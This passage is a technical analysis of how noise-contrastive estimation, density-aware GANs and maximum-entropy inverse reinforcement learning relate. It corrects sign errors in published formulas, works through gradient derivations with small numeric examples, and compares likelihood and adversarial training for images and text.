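Later work on energy-based models used the same remedy, training a noise model alongside the energy. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (Xu, 2022) describes several such methods, which need more memory and make training more complicated. Xu instead uses earlier copies of the energy-based model as the noise, much like the self-contrastive estimation that Goodfellow analysed in 2014.

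### Where each method keeps its model of the data

The similarity between NCE and GANs was already known in 2014. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, showed that both use the same classification objective, but NCE learns a density inside the discriminator and keeps the generator fixed, while a GAN learns the generator and has no explicit density in its discriminator. Goodfellow concluded that the two methods were less closely related than people had believed. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, described NCE as a special case of a GAN, with a fixed generator and a discriminator restricted to a form that depends on the model.

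The density-aware construction keeps the restricted discriminator and trains the generator.

| | NCE | Ordinary GAN | Density-aware GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of contrasting samples | Fixed noise | Trained generator | Trained generator |
| What the discriminator learns | Numerator p_θ | Ratio p/q as one output | Numerator p_θ |
| Must q have a computable density? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result of training | Density model | Sampler | Density model and sampler |
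| Discriminator when q = p | ½ everywhere, p_θ intact | ½ everywhere | ½ everywhere, p_θ intact |

Each discriminator update in the density-aware GAN is a step of NCE, with the current generator as the noise distribution. Goodfellow's distinction still applies to the two halves of the method, because the discriminator fits a density to the data and the generator then learns to sample from that density.

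Finn and colleagues do not mention this precedent or cite any paper on NCE, although two of their 27 references, the original GAN paper and *f-GAN*, discuss NCE. The form of the discriminator and the learned Z were not new in 2016. The new elements were a generator trained on the learned cost and the link to guided cost learning.

### Signs in the published formulas

Readers who compare the papers will find signs that disagree. Let D be the probability that a sample is real, and let low cost or energy mean high probability. The generator should then minimise log(1 − D) − log D or, equivalently, maximise log D − log(1 − D). Three printed formulas conflict with their own papers' definitions:

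| Formula | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues, loss for the energy | 𝔼_p[−E] − log(estimate of Z) | 𝔼_p[E] + log(estimate of Z) |
| Finn and colleagues, discriminator for energy-based models | σ(E − log q), with a trainable bias | σ(−E − log q), with a trainable bias |
| Fu and colleagues, reward in the background section | log(1 − D) − log D | log D − log(1 − D) |

The printed energy loss is the average log-likelihood, so minimising it would make the data less probable. Similarly, with the early generator and a bias of −log Z, the printed sigmoid would give the highest-cost of the three trajectories a D of 0.91 instead of 0.15. Reversing the meaning of E would not fix the formulas, because Finn and colleagues define the model as exp(−E)/Z and train the generator to lower E. Both sign errors are in their section on energy-based models and do not affect the proof,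 because the earlier derivation for costs has the correct signs.

Fu and colleagues give the correct reward in their algorithm and in their appendix, where it simplifies to f − log π. The reward in their background section is identical to the generator's loss in the 2016 paper, so they probably copied the loss and called it a reward without changing its sign. A policy trained to maximise this version would move away from the demonstrations.

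GAIL reverses the labels deliberately, and this causes no error. Its cost, log D, becomes log(1 − D) under the usual labels, which is the minimax generator loss.

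## The discriminator's update and the maximum-entropy gradient

Finn and colleagues prove the equivalence in three parts, two about the discriminator and one about the generator's loss. The discriminator parts show that the Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and that at this Z the discriminator's gradient for the cost equals the gradient of the sampled maximum-entropy IRL loss. The algebra is correct in both, but the sampled loss in the proof uses an approximate density for the demonstrations, so its gradient can be far from the gradient of the true likelihood.

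### The Z that minimises the loss

The proof uses two mixtures. Samples in the discriminator's training set come from μ = ½p + ½q, half demonstrations and half generated trajectories. The density of the demonstrations, p, is unknown, so the proof also defines μ̃ = ½p_θ + ½q, with the current model in place of p. Then D = p_θ/(2μ̃) and 1 − D = q/(2μ̃), and the discriminator's loss becomes

L_D = log Z + 𝔼_p[c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_q[log q(τ)] + 2𝔼_μ[log μ̃(τ)] + 2 log 2

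The published version leaves out the constant 2 log 2, which does not affect any gradient. The term 2𝔼_μ[log μ̃] comes from adding an average over demonstrations to an average over generated samples. This requires the loss to weight the two kinds of sample equally.

Only log Z and the μ̃ term depend on Z. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/Z − 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / (Z² μ̃(τ))] = 0, and hence Z = 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

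This equation has the form of an importance-sampling estimate with samples from μ, but Z also appears inside the density μ̃ in the denominator, so training has to find Z numerically. Since exp(−c_θ)/(Zμ̃) = 2D, the equation is equivalent to 𝔼_μ[D] = ½. This is a familiar property of logistic classifiers, whose average predicted probability equals the share of positive examples when the bias is optimal. The loss is convex in the bias, −log Z, so there is only one solution.

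True importance sampling divides by μ, the density that produced the samples, so the average is ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ for any cost. The proof instead divides by μ̃, which equals μ if the current model already matches the demonstrations. GCL used a fitted Gaussian for this density, so the proof establishes an equivalence with a variant of GCL, not with the exact algorithm that ran on the robot.

### The gradient for the cost

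Differentiating L_D with respect to the cost parameters, with Z fixed, gives

∇L_D = 𝔼_p[∇c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_μ[(exp(−c_θ(τ)) / (Z μ̃(τ))) ∇c_θ(τ)]

The sampled IRL loss is 𝔼_p[c_θ(τ)] + log 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ))/μ̃(τ)]. Its gradient is

𝔼_p[∇c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_μ[(exp(−c_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)) ∇c_θ(τ)] / 𝔼_μ[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)]

When Z minimises the discriminator's loss, the final denominator equals Z and the two gradients are identical.

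The IRL gradient treats μ̃ as a constant, although μ̃ depends on the cost. Finn and colleagues justify this by noting that μ̃ stands for the density of the samples, and changing the cost does not change how existing samples were drawn. Suppose p, q and p_θ are all equal, so the cost is already correct. Differentiating through the cost inside μ̃, while still holding Z fixed there, would halve the second term and leave a gradient of ½𝔼_p[∇c_θ], so training would move away from the correct cost.

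The proof also requires Z to be at its optimum for the current cost, whereas a real discriminator adjusts Z and the cost together by gradient descent. If Z lags behind, an update can move a cost in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the expert chooses between two trajectories with probabilities p = (0.8, 0.2), and the generator chooses between them with probabilities q = (0.9, 0.1). Both trajectories currently have cost 0, so the true partition function is 2. If Z starts at 1, the gradient with respect to the two costs is about (−0.095, −0.073), so a descent step raises both costs, and raises the cost of the expert's preferred trajectory more. With Z at its optimum, the step correctly lowers the preferred trajectory's cost and raises the other.

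The objective also assumes deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, the two gradients still match, but Gleave and Toyer show that the shared objective can then predict behaviour incorrectly. In their example, a long route always reaches the goal, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the agent can select the shortcut's successful outcome for a small penalty of log 2. If later rewards are discounted enough, the model predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut, even though it is far worse on average.

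### How the discriminator's gradient differs from the exact one

The definition of D implies that qD = (1 − D)p_θ. Splitting the average over μ into its two halves and substituting this gives

∇L_D = Σ_τ (1 − D(τ)) (p(τ) − p_θ(τ)) ∇c_θ(τ)

where p_θ uses the learned Z. (For continuous trajectories, the sum becomes an integral.) Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, derived the same formula for NCE, with the opposite sign because they maximise. It holds for any value of Z, optimal or not.

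Written in the same form, the exact likelihood gradient is

∇L = Σ_τ (p(τ) − exp(−c_θ(τ))/Z_true) ∇c_θ(τ), where Z_true is the true partition function

The discriminator's gradient therefore differs in two ways. It multiplies each trajectory's contribution by 1 − D, and it uses the learned Z in place of Z_true. Both effects depend on the generator, which does not appear in the exact gradient at all. For the two-trajectory example, with Z at its optimum:

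| | q = (0.9, 0.1) | q = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True partition function | 2 | 2 |
| Learned Z | 1.449 | 2 |
| Average of plain importance sampling from q | 2 | 2 |
| Discriminator's gradient | (0.062, −0.062) | (0.15, −0.15) |
| Exact gradient | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.3) |

With the first generator, the discriminator's gradient is about a fifth of the exact one. The learned Z is too low because the second trajectory gets too little weight. Its density in the mixture μ is 0.15, so its correct importance weight is 1/0.15 = 6.67. But the model gives it a p_θ of 0.69, well above the expert's 0.2, which raises μ̃ to 0.395 and lowers the weight to 2.53.

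With two trajectories and an optimal Z, the two gradients can differ only in size, but with three they can also differ in direction. Let the expert's probabilities be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the costs all 0, and the generator's probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The exact gradient is (0.167, 0.067, −0.233), and the discriminator's is about (0.039, −0.004, −0.035). The signs differ for the second trajectory. The expert takes it more often than its probability under the model, yet a discriminator step would make it slightly less probable. The step still improves the likelihood overall because it changes the other two costs in the right direction.

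### When the generator matches the model

In the table's second column, q equals the normalised model, and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient. This holds whenever q = exp(−c_θ)/Z_true, because the best Z is then Z_true, D is one half for every trajectory, and the formula reduces to ½ Σ_τ (p − p_θ)∇c_θ.

The factor of one half comes from using the model's density in place of p, the density of the demonstrations. When q = p_θ, the mixture μ̃ equals p_θ, so all samples, including the demonstrations, have the same weight. The average that should represent the model is therefore half demonstrations and half model samples, and subtracting it from the average over demonstrations leaves half the difference. If p were known and the weights used the true μ, the same samples would give the full gradient.

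Goodfellow had proved this result in 2014 for a procedure called self-contrastive estimation. After every learning step, the procedure copies the current model and uses the copy, q, as the noise distribution for NCE. The expected gradient is half the log-likelihood gradient, so doubling the learning rate corrects the difference. The copy must be held constant when differentiating with respect to θ. If q changed along with θ, D would be one half for every θ and the gradient would be zero. The proof by Finn and colleagues likewise requires μ̃ to be held constant.

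Goodfellow also points out that two methods can have the same gradient but different objectives. Maximum likelihood has one fixed objective, while self-contrastive estimation creates a new one at each step. At the start of every step, the classification loss is 2 log 2, about 1.386, however good the model is. A discriminator loss near 1.386 therefore shows that the generator matches the model, but not whether either matches the expert.

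The cost update in GAN-GCL, the trajectory-level GAN with the density-aware discriminator, would match the likelihood gradient up to this factor if the policy were fully retrained after every change to the cost. That would require solving a reinforcement learning problem at each step, which guided cost learning was designed to avoid. With only a few policy updates per cost update, q lags behind p_θ, which distorts the gradient.

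### More generated samples per demonstration

Another way to approach the likelihood gradient is to use more generated samples. With ν of them per demonstration, the weight in the gradient becomes

1 − D(τ) = νq(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + νq(τ))

As ν grows, this weight tends to 1 wherever q is positive. The optimal Z then tends to Z_true, and Mnih and Teh note that the whole gradient tends to the maximum-likelihood gradient. The generator need not match the model, though a poor match requires a larger ν. In the two-trajectory example with q = (0.9, 0.1):

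| Generated samples per demonstration | Learned Z | Gradient for the first cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.449 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 1.796 | 0.229 |
| 100 | 1.974 | 0.292 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.3 |

Mnih and Teh tested this on language models that predict a word from the two words before it. Exact maximum likelihood was feasible because the vocabulary had only 10,000 words. They trained on about 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and drew noise words in proportion to their overall frequency. They measured test perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

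| Training method | Test perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 163.5 | 21 hours |
| NCE, 1 noise word per data word | 192.5 | 1.5 hours |
| NCE, 5 noise words | 172.6 | 1.5 hours |
| NCE, 25 noise words | 163.1 | 1.5 hours |
| NCE, 100 noise words | 159.1 | 1.5 hours |

The choice of noise also mattered less as the number of samples grew. Noise that picked all words equally often was almost 100 points worse with one sample, but about 14 points worse with 100. Extra samples are much harder to collect in robotics, where 100 per demonstration would mean 2,500 robot runs for 25 demonstrations. Reusing old runs means fewer new runs, but the classifier then needs the density of the whole pool.

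Mnih and Teh also tried plain importance sampling, but it diverged in almost every run because a few samples received enormous weights as the model moved away from the noise distribution. NCE avoids this problem because its weights always lie between 0 and 1. The density-aware discriminator's weights are also bounded, since its relative importance weight, exp(−c_θ)/(Zμ̃), equals 2D and cannot exceed 2. This bound comes from the same substitution that biases its estimate of Z.

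### The claim of an unbiased estimate

Finn and colleagues say that knowing the generator's density gives "an unbiased estimate of the partition function" without any assumptions about the generator. They contrast this with Kim and Bengio's energy-based method, which used no importance weights and gave a correct estimate only when the generator sampled from the model.

The example contradicts this claim for the discriminator in their proof. The learned Z of 1.449 comes from an exact average over the mixture, so more samples would bring the estimate closer to 1.449, not to the true value of 2. Sampling from q alone and dividing by q gives an unbiased estimate, which averages 2 for both generators in the table. Sampling from the mixture and dividing by its true density is also unbiased, but it requires knowing p. The general formula in their section on energy-based models has "an estimate for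 the data density" in its denominator, so it is unbiased only if that estimate is exact. The contrast with Kim and Bengio is smaller than it appears, because when the cost is still wrong, the discriminator's Z also generally depends on how well the generator matches the model.

In *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023) studied the classifier's estimate when the energy is known and only Z has to be learned. The NCE estimate then belongs to a family of importance-sampling estimators that Meng and Wong described in 1996. It approaches plain importance sampling when nearly all the samples are noise, and approaches a reversed version, which uses only data, when nearly all the samples are data. In between, it has no explicit formula, which is why Z appears on both sides of the equation in the 2016 proof. The estimate converges to the true partition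 function if the data follow exp(−E)/Z. This condition fails during IRL training because the cost is still wrong.

Even an unbiased estimate of Z would not make the training gradient unbiased, because the likelihood contains log Z. With a single sample from q = (0.9, 0.1), the importance-sampling estimate is 1.11 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise. The estimate averages 2, the true value of Z, but its logarithm averages 0.33 rather than log 2 ≈ 0.69. This error shrinks with more samples, whereas the error from replacing p with p_θ shrinks only if the model improves.

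### The objection that the gradient is biased

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in an appendix to *f-IRL* that GAN-GCL is not equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL because it uses biased importance weights, and that it may therefore optimise a different objective. They make the argument for adversarial IRL (AIRL), a later single-step method that makes an additional approximation of its own, and then extend the conclusion to GAN-GCL. They say the weights are correct only at the global optimum, where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator is also optimal.

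The formula for ∇L_D supports most of this. Away from the optimum, the discriminator's gradient is generally not the likelihood gradient, and the examples above show that the difference can be large. But the restriction to the global optimum is slightly too strong, because the two gradients are proportional whenever the generator matches the current model, even if the model is still far from the expert.

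Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, states the required condition in a proof for single steps. The condition, which Kang calls sampler-consistency, is that the actual mixture of expert and policy samples equals the mixture that the discriminator's formula implies. For whole trajectories, this would mean μ = μ̃ and, since q is known, p = p_θ. Both gradients are then zero. The condition is therefore a useful approximation near the end of training, but it cannot explain why earlier updates should follow the likelihood.

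### Why the minimum can still be correct

A biased gradient can still lead to the right answer if it is zero in the right place. The factor 1 − D changes the size of each trajectory's contribution, but when p_θ = p every contribution is zero. NCE theory establishes when training has to end there. The uniqueness result of Gutmann and Hyvärinen covers unlimited data and a fully flexible model. They also proved that, for a model with a finite number of parameters, the estimate converges to the true values as data accumulate. The noise still has to cover the data, and three further conditions apply:

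- The model can represent the data density exactly for some setting of its parameters.
- The average loss on the samples approaches the expected loss uniformly over all parameter settings.
- A certain matrix has full rank, so that different parameters near the solution give detectably different models.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the global optimum. In the two-trajectory example, either generator leads to the same solution if it stays fixed and training continues, even though the initial gradient with q = (0.9, 0.1) was only a fifth of the exact one. At that solution, the second trajectory's cost is higher than the first's by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and the learned Z equals the true partition function.

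Finn and colleagues' claim that their training is consistent is therefore justified under these conditions, one of which concerns the generator. Suppose q = (1, 0), so that the generator never takes the second trajectory. When the two costs are equal, the best Z is 1.25 and the gradient for both costs is zero, so training stops even though the costs should differ by 1.386. The demonstrations in the mixture include the second trajectory, but this does not help, because the discriminator can classify that trajectory perfectly whatever its cost. With the true mixture density in the weights, the same demonstrations would have given the full gradient of (0.3, −0.3).

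The condition that the model can represent the data also matters. Let the expert choose three trajectories with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and suppose the cost function cannot distinguish the first two. Maximum likelihood gives each of them a probability of 0.4, so the third trajectory costs log 2 = 0.69 more. The classifier's answer depends on the generator:

| Generator | Extra cost of the third trajectory |
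|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), equal to the best model | 0.69 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), equal to the expert | 0.83 |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.55 |

GAN-GCL gives the same cost as maximum likelihood when the generator matches the model, but not when it copies the expert perfectly. This suggests a second way for GAN-GCL to be correct. For any cost function, if training converges to a point where the generator equals the normalised model, the discriminator's gradient at that point is half the likelihood gradient, so when one is zero, so is the other. GAN-GCL can therefore be correct with an imperfect generator if the cost function is flexible enough, or with a restricted cost function if the generator matches the model. Neither guarantee applies when both the generator and the cost function are limited, as with a Gaussian policy and a simple cost.

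Flexibility is also a risk when demonstrations are few. A neural network that can represent any density can also separate 25 demonstrations from a finite set of generated trajectories without error. It can then drive the loss to zero by lowering the cost of the demonstrations and raising the cost of everything else without limit. The theorem's uniform convergence condition rules this out, but practitioners have to prevent it by regularising the network, stopping early or continually generating new trajectories.

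In *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) calculated which noise minimises the error of the estimated parameters, and found that it is not a perfect copy of the data. For estimating the variance of a Gaussian with one noise sample per data sample, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. In a 2023 paper, they found that the gain over copying the data can be modest, so this is a weak reason to change the generator's target. The 2022 result does suggest that a generator somewhat broader than the expert need not harm the cost estimate.

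### What an optimal discriminator adds

Finn and colleagues remark during the proof that when the cost and Z are both optimised, p_θ estimates p and μ̃ estimates μ. This explains why μ̃ is a reasonable substitute, but their two equalities do not depend on it. They need only the best Z for whatever cost the discriminator currently has. Stronger conclusions need further conditions:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
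|---|---|
| The gradient is Σ (1 − D)(p − p_θ)∇c_θ | Equal weight for real and generated samples |
| Z solves the importance-sampling equation, and the gradient equals that of the sampled IRL loss | Also: the best Z for the current cost, and constant importance weights in the IRL loss |
| Z equals the true partition function, and the gradient is half the likelihood gradient | Also: a generator equal to the normalised model |
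| p_θ equals p, so the cost can be recovered | An optimal cost and Z, a cost function that can represent p, and a generator that covers p |

The last row does not require the generator to equal the model. Surveys often describe the equivalence at convergence. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, says that the construction recovers maximum-entropy IRL when the optimisation converges, because the generator's density is then proportional to the exponential of the reward. This describes only the solution, and it could be true even if the updates leading there differed from those of maximum likelihood.

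Recovery "up to a constant" means that an optimal discriminator determines the differences between trajectories' costs, but not a constant added to all of them, because a change in Z can cancel it. If the cost network has its own adjustable offset and Z is a separate parameter, infinitely many parameter settings are therefore equivalent. Strictly, this violates the full-rank condition, but it is harmless because all of these settings give the same p_θ.

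The constant applies to whole trajectories. Adding 0.1 to the cost of each step does not change the model if every episode has 50 steps, since each total rises by 5. If episodes vary in length, the same addition does change the model, because it lowers the probability of long episodes relative to short ones. The trajectory totals also do not determine how the cost is divided among the steps. Two step-level costs with the same totals have the same likelihood, and a trajectory-level discriminator cannot distinguish them.

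## The generator's update and the comparison with maximum likelihood

The third part of Finn and colleagues' proof shows that the generator's loss in their GAN equals the policy's loss in guided cost learning plus a constant. The policy's loss is expected cost minus entropy. Unlike the discriminator's update, the generator's update involves no approximate weights. It doesn't require an optimal discriminator or a good value of Z, but it does depend on which generator loss the GAN uses.

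### From log-odds to cost minus entropy

The loss in the proof is the sum of the minimax and non-saturating losses:

L_G = 𝔼_q[log(1 − D(τ)) − log D(τ)]

The quantity inside the average is the negative of the discriminator's log-odds, which are log p_θ(τ) − log q(τ). This gives

L_G = 𝔼_q[log q(τ) − log p_θ(τ)] = 𝔼_q[c_θ(τ)] + 𝔼_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

Z is a parameter of the discriminator, so log Z is constant while the generator trains. L_G equals KL(q ‖ p_θ) plus log Z − log Z_true, where Z_true is the true partition function. That difference is zero when Z equals Z_true and does not affect the generator's gradient otherwise.

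This derivation is algebraic, so it holds for any cost, including the random one at the start of training. The density-aware discriminator therefore always gives the generator the exact loss for the current model, although that model may still describe the expert poorly. An unconstrained discriminator's log-odds equal log p − log q only at the optimum, so a badly trained one gives the generator a poor estimate of its loss.

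For a policy in an environment with deterministic dynamics, log q(τ) is a sum of log action probabilities, apart from a term for the starting state that the policy cannot change. Minimising L_G therefore means maximising the expected total of

−c_θ(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)

over the steps of an episode. This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, with −log π as the entropy bonus.

Random transitions complicate this a little. Gleave and Toyer split a trajectory's entropy into causal entropy, which comes from the agent's choices, and entropy from the transitions. If the model p_θ includes the transition probabilities, they cancel in the loss and only causal entropy remains. If it leaves them out, the loss also rewards actions with uncertain outcomes. Even when they cancel, a policy may be unable to match p_θ because it chooses actions but not their outcomes, as in the earlier example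 of the risky shortcut.

The entropy term must also change with the policy. If an implementation freezes the discriminator, with an old density q_old inside it, and then trains the policy to convergence, the reward is −c_θ − log Z − log q_old. This reward has no penalty for concentrating on one trajectory, so the best policy always picks the trajectory with the highest p_θ/q_old. A single small gradient step avoids this problem because ∇log q averages to zero under q, so the frozen and updated rewards have the same expected gradient.

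### Why neither standard loss is enough

Write ρ for the ratio p_θ/q, so that D = ρ/(1 + ρ). The reward for a trajectory is the negative of its loss. For the three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2 and the early generator that picks them with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, the rewards are:

| Generator loss | Reward | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both | log ρ | 1.20 | −0.20 | −1.71 |
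| Minimax alone | log(1 + ρ) | 1.46 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Non-saturating alone | log ρ − log(1 + ρ) | −0.26 | −0.80 | −1.88 |

All the rewards rank trajectories in the same order, but only the first equals −c_θ − log q plus a constant. The minimax reward flattens for trajectories the generator produces far too often, and the non-saturating reward flattens for those it produces far too rarely. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe the same contrast for imitation learning. They find that log D discourages a policy from visiting a state–action pair more often than the expert does, whereas the log-odds also encourage it to visit pairs it has neglected.

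When the generator is trained on the sum of the two losses, an error in Z is harmless because it shifts every reward equally. With either loss alone, the error changes the relative rewards. In this example, halving Z widens the gap between the first two trajectories' rewards under the minimax loss from 0.87 to 1.07.

A generator flexible enough to represent p_θ can reach it with any of the three losses. For a limited generator the choice matters more. If p_θ is normalised and each generator step holds D fixed, the minimax loss follows the gradient of twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between q and p_θ, and the non-saturating loss follows the gradient of KL(q ‖ p_θ) minus that amount. Suppose p_θ has learned the earlier three-outcome distribution (0.495, 0.01, 0.495) exactly, and the generator has to be either the spread-out model or the one-peak model:

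| Generator loss | What it reduces | Spread out | One peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both | KL(q ‖ p_θ) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Minimax alone | 2 JS | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Non-saturating alone | KL(q ‖ p_θ) − 2 JS | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The minimax loss is lower for the spread-out generator, while the other two losses are lower for the one with a single peak. This affects Finn and colleagues' case for adversarial training, which relies on the generator seeking peaks.

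### The case for a discriminator when likelihood is available

The density-aware discriminator requires a generator whose density can be computed, but such a generator can be trained by maximum likelihood without a discriminator. Finn and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that using the discriminator may still be worthwhile.

The argument assumes a generator that is too simple to fit its data. Maximum likelihood is mode-covering, so it makes such a generator put much of its probability between the modes, on unrealistic images, nonsensical sentences or poor robot behaviour. An energy function trained by maximum likelihood has the same tendency, but it is usually much easier to make flexible enough to describe the data well, because it doesn't have to be sampled from directly. The generator is then trained to minimise KL(q ‖ p_θ), which is mode-seeking, so it concentrates on some of the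 modes and avoids the gaps between them. Its samples would be more realistic but less varied than if it had been trained by maximum likelihood.

This argument assumes a limited generator, a more flexible energy, and a user who prefers realism to coverage. If the generator can represent the data, adversarial training and maximum likelihood have the same solution. If the energy is no more flexible than the generator, it will also be low in the gaps in the data, and the generator will learn to sample from them. Limited generators are common in robotics, where policies are often Gaussian. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that such policies often cannot match the expert exactly, and that the choice of divergence then has a large effect. The argument also assumes that adversarial training gets close to its optimum, which has been harder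 to achieve in practice than the other conditions.

Finn and colleagues draw their evidence from imitation learning, where behavioural cloning is maximum likelihood for policies. A cloned policy that makes a small mistake reaches a state the expert rarely visited, where it is more likely to make further mistakes, so the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning had imitated behaviour that cloning could not, and Finn and colleagues call the expected benefit for generative models "precisely analogous".

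Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the direction of the KL divergence explains that success. They compared cloning with two adversarial methods on simulated robots. One minimises the mode-seeking divergence between the policy's and the expert's state–action pairs, and the other minimises the mode-covering one. With four demonstrations, the average returns (higher is better) were:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial, mode-seeking | Adversarial, mode-covering |
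|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods beat cloning by a wide margin, so the gain did not come from mode-seeking. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute it to matching the states the expert visits as well as the actions taken there. They leave open whether mode-seeking helps when experts solve a task in several distinct ways, which their benchmarks were not designed to test. Ni and colleagues point out that the mode-seeking method, which Ghasemipour and colleagues call AIRL, uses an ordinary discriminator instead of AIRL's density-aware one. This limits the experiment as evidence about AIRL, but not as evidence about the KL direction. Inverse reinforcement learning does outperform cloning, but that is weak support for an argument about limited generators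 and modes.

### Image generators trained both ways

Finn and colleagues suggested trying adversarial training on generators with computable densities, such as invertible networks. Two groups did so in 2017, but they used a Wasserstein GAN instead of the density-aware discriminator. A Wasserstein GAN trains a critic to score real images above generated ones, with a limit on how steeply the score can change, and trains the generator to produce images that score higher. These experiments test whether adversarial training improves a given generator's samples, but they don't test the method of learning a flexible energy function and training the generator to minimize a KL divergence.

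Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, trained the same invertible generator by maximum likelihood, by the Wasserstein loss, and by a weighted combination of the two. They used one architecture for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and another for MNIST (handwritten digits). The Inception and MODE scores in the table rate samples using a trained classifier, and higher is better. The other columns give the negative log-likelihood of test images, and lower is better.

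| Training | CIFAR-10 Inception score | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | MNIST MODE score | MNIST nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 | 7.42 | −3,335 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 5.76 | 8.53 | 9.24 | −1,604 |
| Both | 3.90 | 4.21 | 9.37 | −3,343 |

The prediction held for sample quality, but adversarial training produced a very poor density. Its 8.53 bits is worse than the 8 bits needed when every pixel value is equally likely, and the likelihood mostly deteriorated as training went on. On MNIST, however, the combined loss did best on both measures. Maximum likelihood directly optimises the quantity in the last column, so a limited generator can't fully explain why it came second there. Optimisation or generalisation probably also played a part.

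Grover and colleagues also tested a baseline that placed an identical Gaussian on every training image and tuned only its width. For some widths, this mixture beat the Wasserstein GAN on both sample score and test likelihood. Its samples are training images with added noise, so a high sample score does not show that a generator has learned much about the data.

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing the first premise in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* by varying the generator's depth. They trained networks with 7, 13 or 19 invertible transformations on 32 by 32 images of celebrity faces. Adversarial training gave more coherent faces, and the difference was clearest for the shallowest network, which learned only locally coherent patches when trained by likelihood. This larger gain for a weaker generator is consistent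 with Finn and colleagues' argument. However, the comparison relies on looking at samples, without a numerical measure of realism.

The densities again came out worse than uniform on held-out faces. All 19,867 validation images had low log-probabilities, so a few outliers don't explain the result. The deepest adversarial generator assigned its own samples an average of −1.12 bits per dimension, compared with 4.35 for the same network trained by likelihood. The figure can be negative because a density can exceed one. Danihelka and colleagues concluded that the generator had concentrated its probability in a region of almost no volume. The gap of 5.47 bits per dimension, over 3,072 dimensions, is about 16,800 bits of entropy per image. L_G has an entropy term that resists such a collapse and the Wasserstein loss does not, so the density-aware GAN need not fail in this way.

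### Text generators and the temperature baseline

For text, likelihood models did better than adversarially trained ones once researchers made the comparison fair by letting the likelihood models trade variety for quality. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. Lowering the temperature below 1 makes the text more conventional and less varied, with no further training.

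Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, used this to re-examine GANs that had reported better text than maximum likelihood. One common test generates training data from a fixed neural network, which can then score any new sequence. The scores below are average negative log-probabilities under that network, so lower means more plausible text:

| Generator | Score |
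|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Trained by inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1, the adversarial generators produce more plausible text than the likelihood model, as predicted in 2016. Lowering the likelihood model's temperature improves plausibility much more than adversarial training does. But the score doesn't measure variety, and at temperature 0.001 the model repeats almost the same sequence, so Caccia and colleagues measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. They also built a GAN from the best published techniques and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the likelihood model. Maximum likelihood still gave better quality at every level of diversity,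 on both the synthetic data and news text.

The apparent gains in the adversarial runs came from a drop in entropy. The generators started from likelihood-trained models, and their entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best ones had the smallest learning rates and long pre-training, so they stayed close to the likelihood solution. Adversarial training did produce mode-seeking, but lowering the sampling temperature of a likelihood-trained model would have had a similar effect with less computation.

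*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a more favourable result for a GAN without likelihood pre-training. Across temperatures, the GAN scored slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure of overall resemblance to real text. Its samples were less locally consistent, and a second measure suggested that they were also less diverse than the likelihood samples.

### Inverse reinforcement learning for large language models

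Most later work starts from a pre-trained language model and compares using demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which is maximum likelihood, with using them to learn a reward. Text fits the theory's assumption of deterministic transitions, because appending a given token to a sequence has only one possible result.

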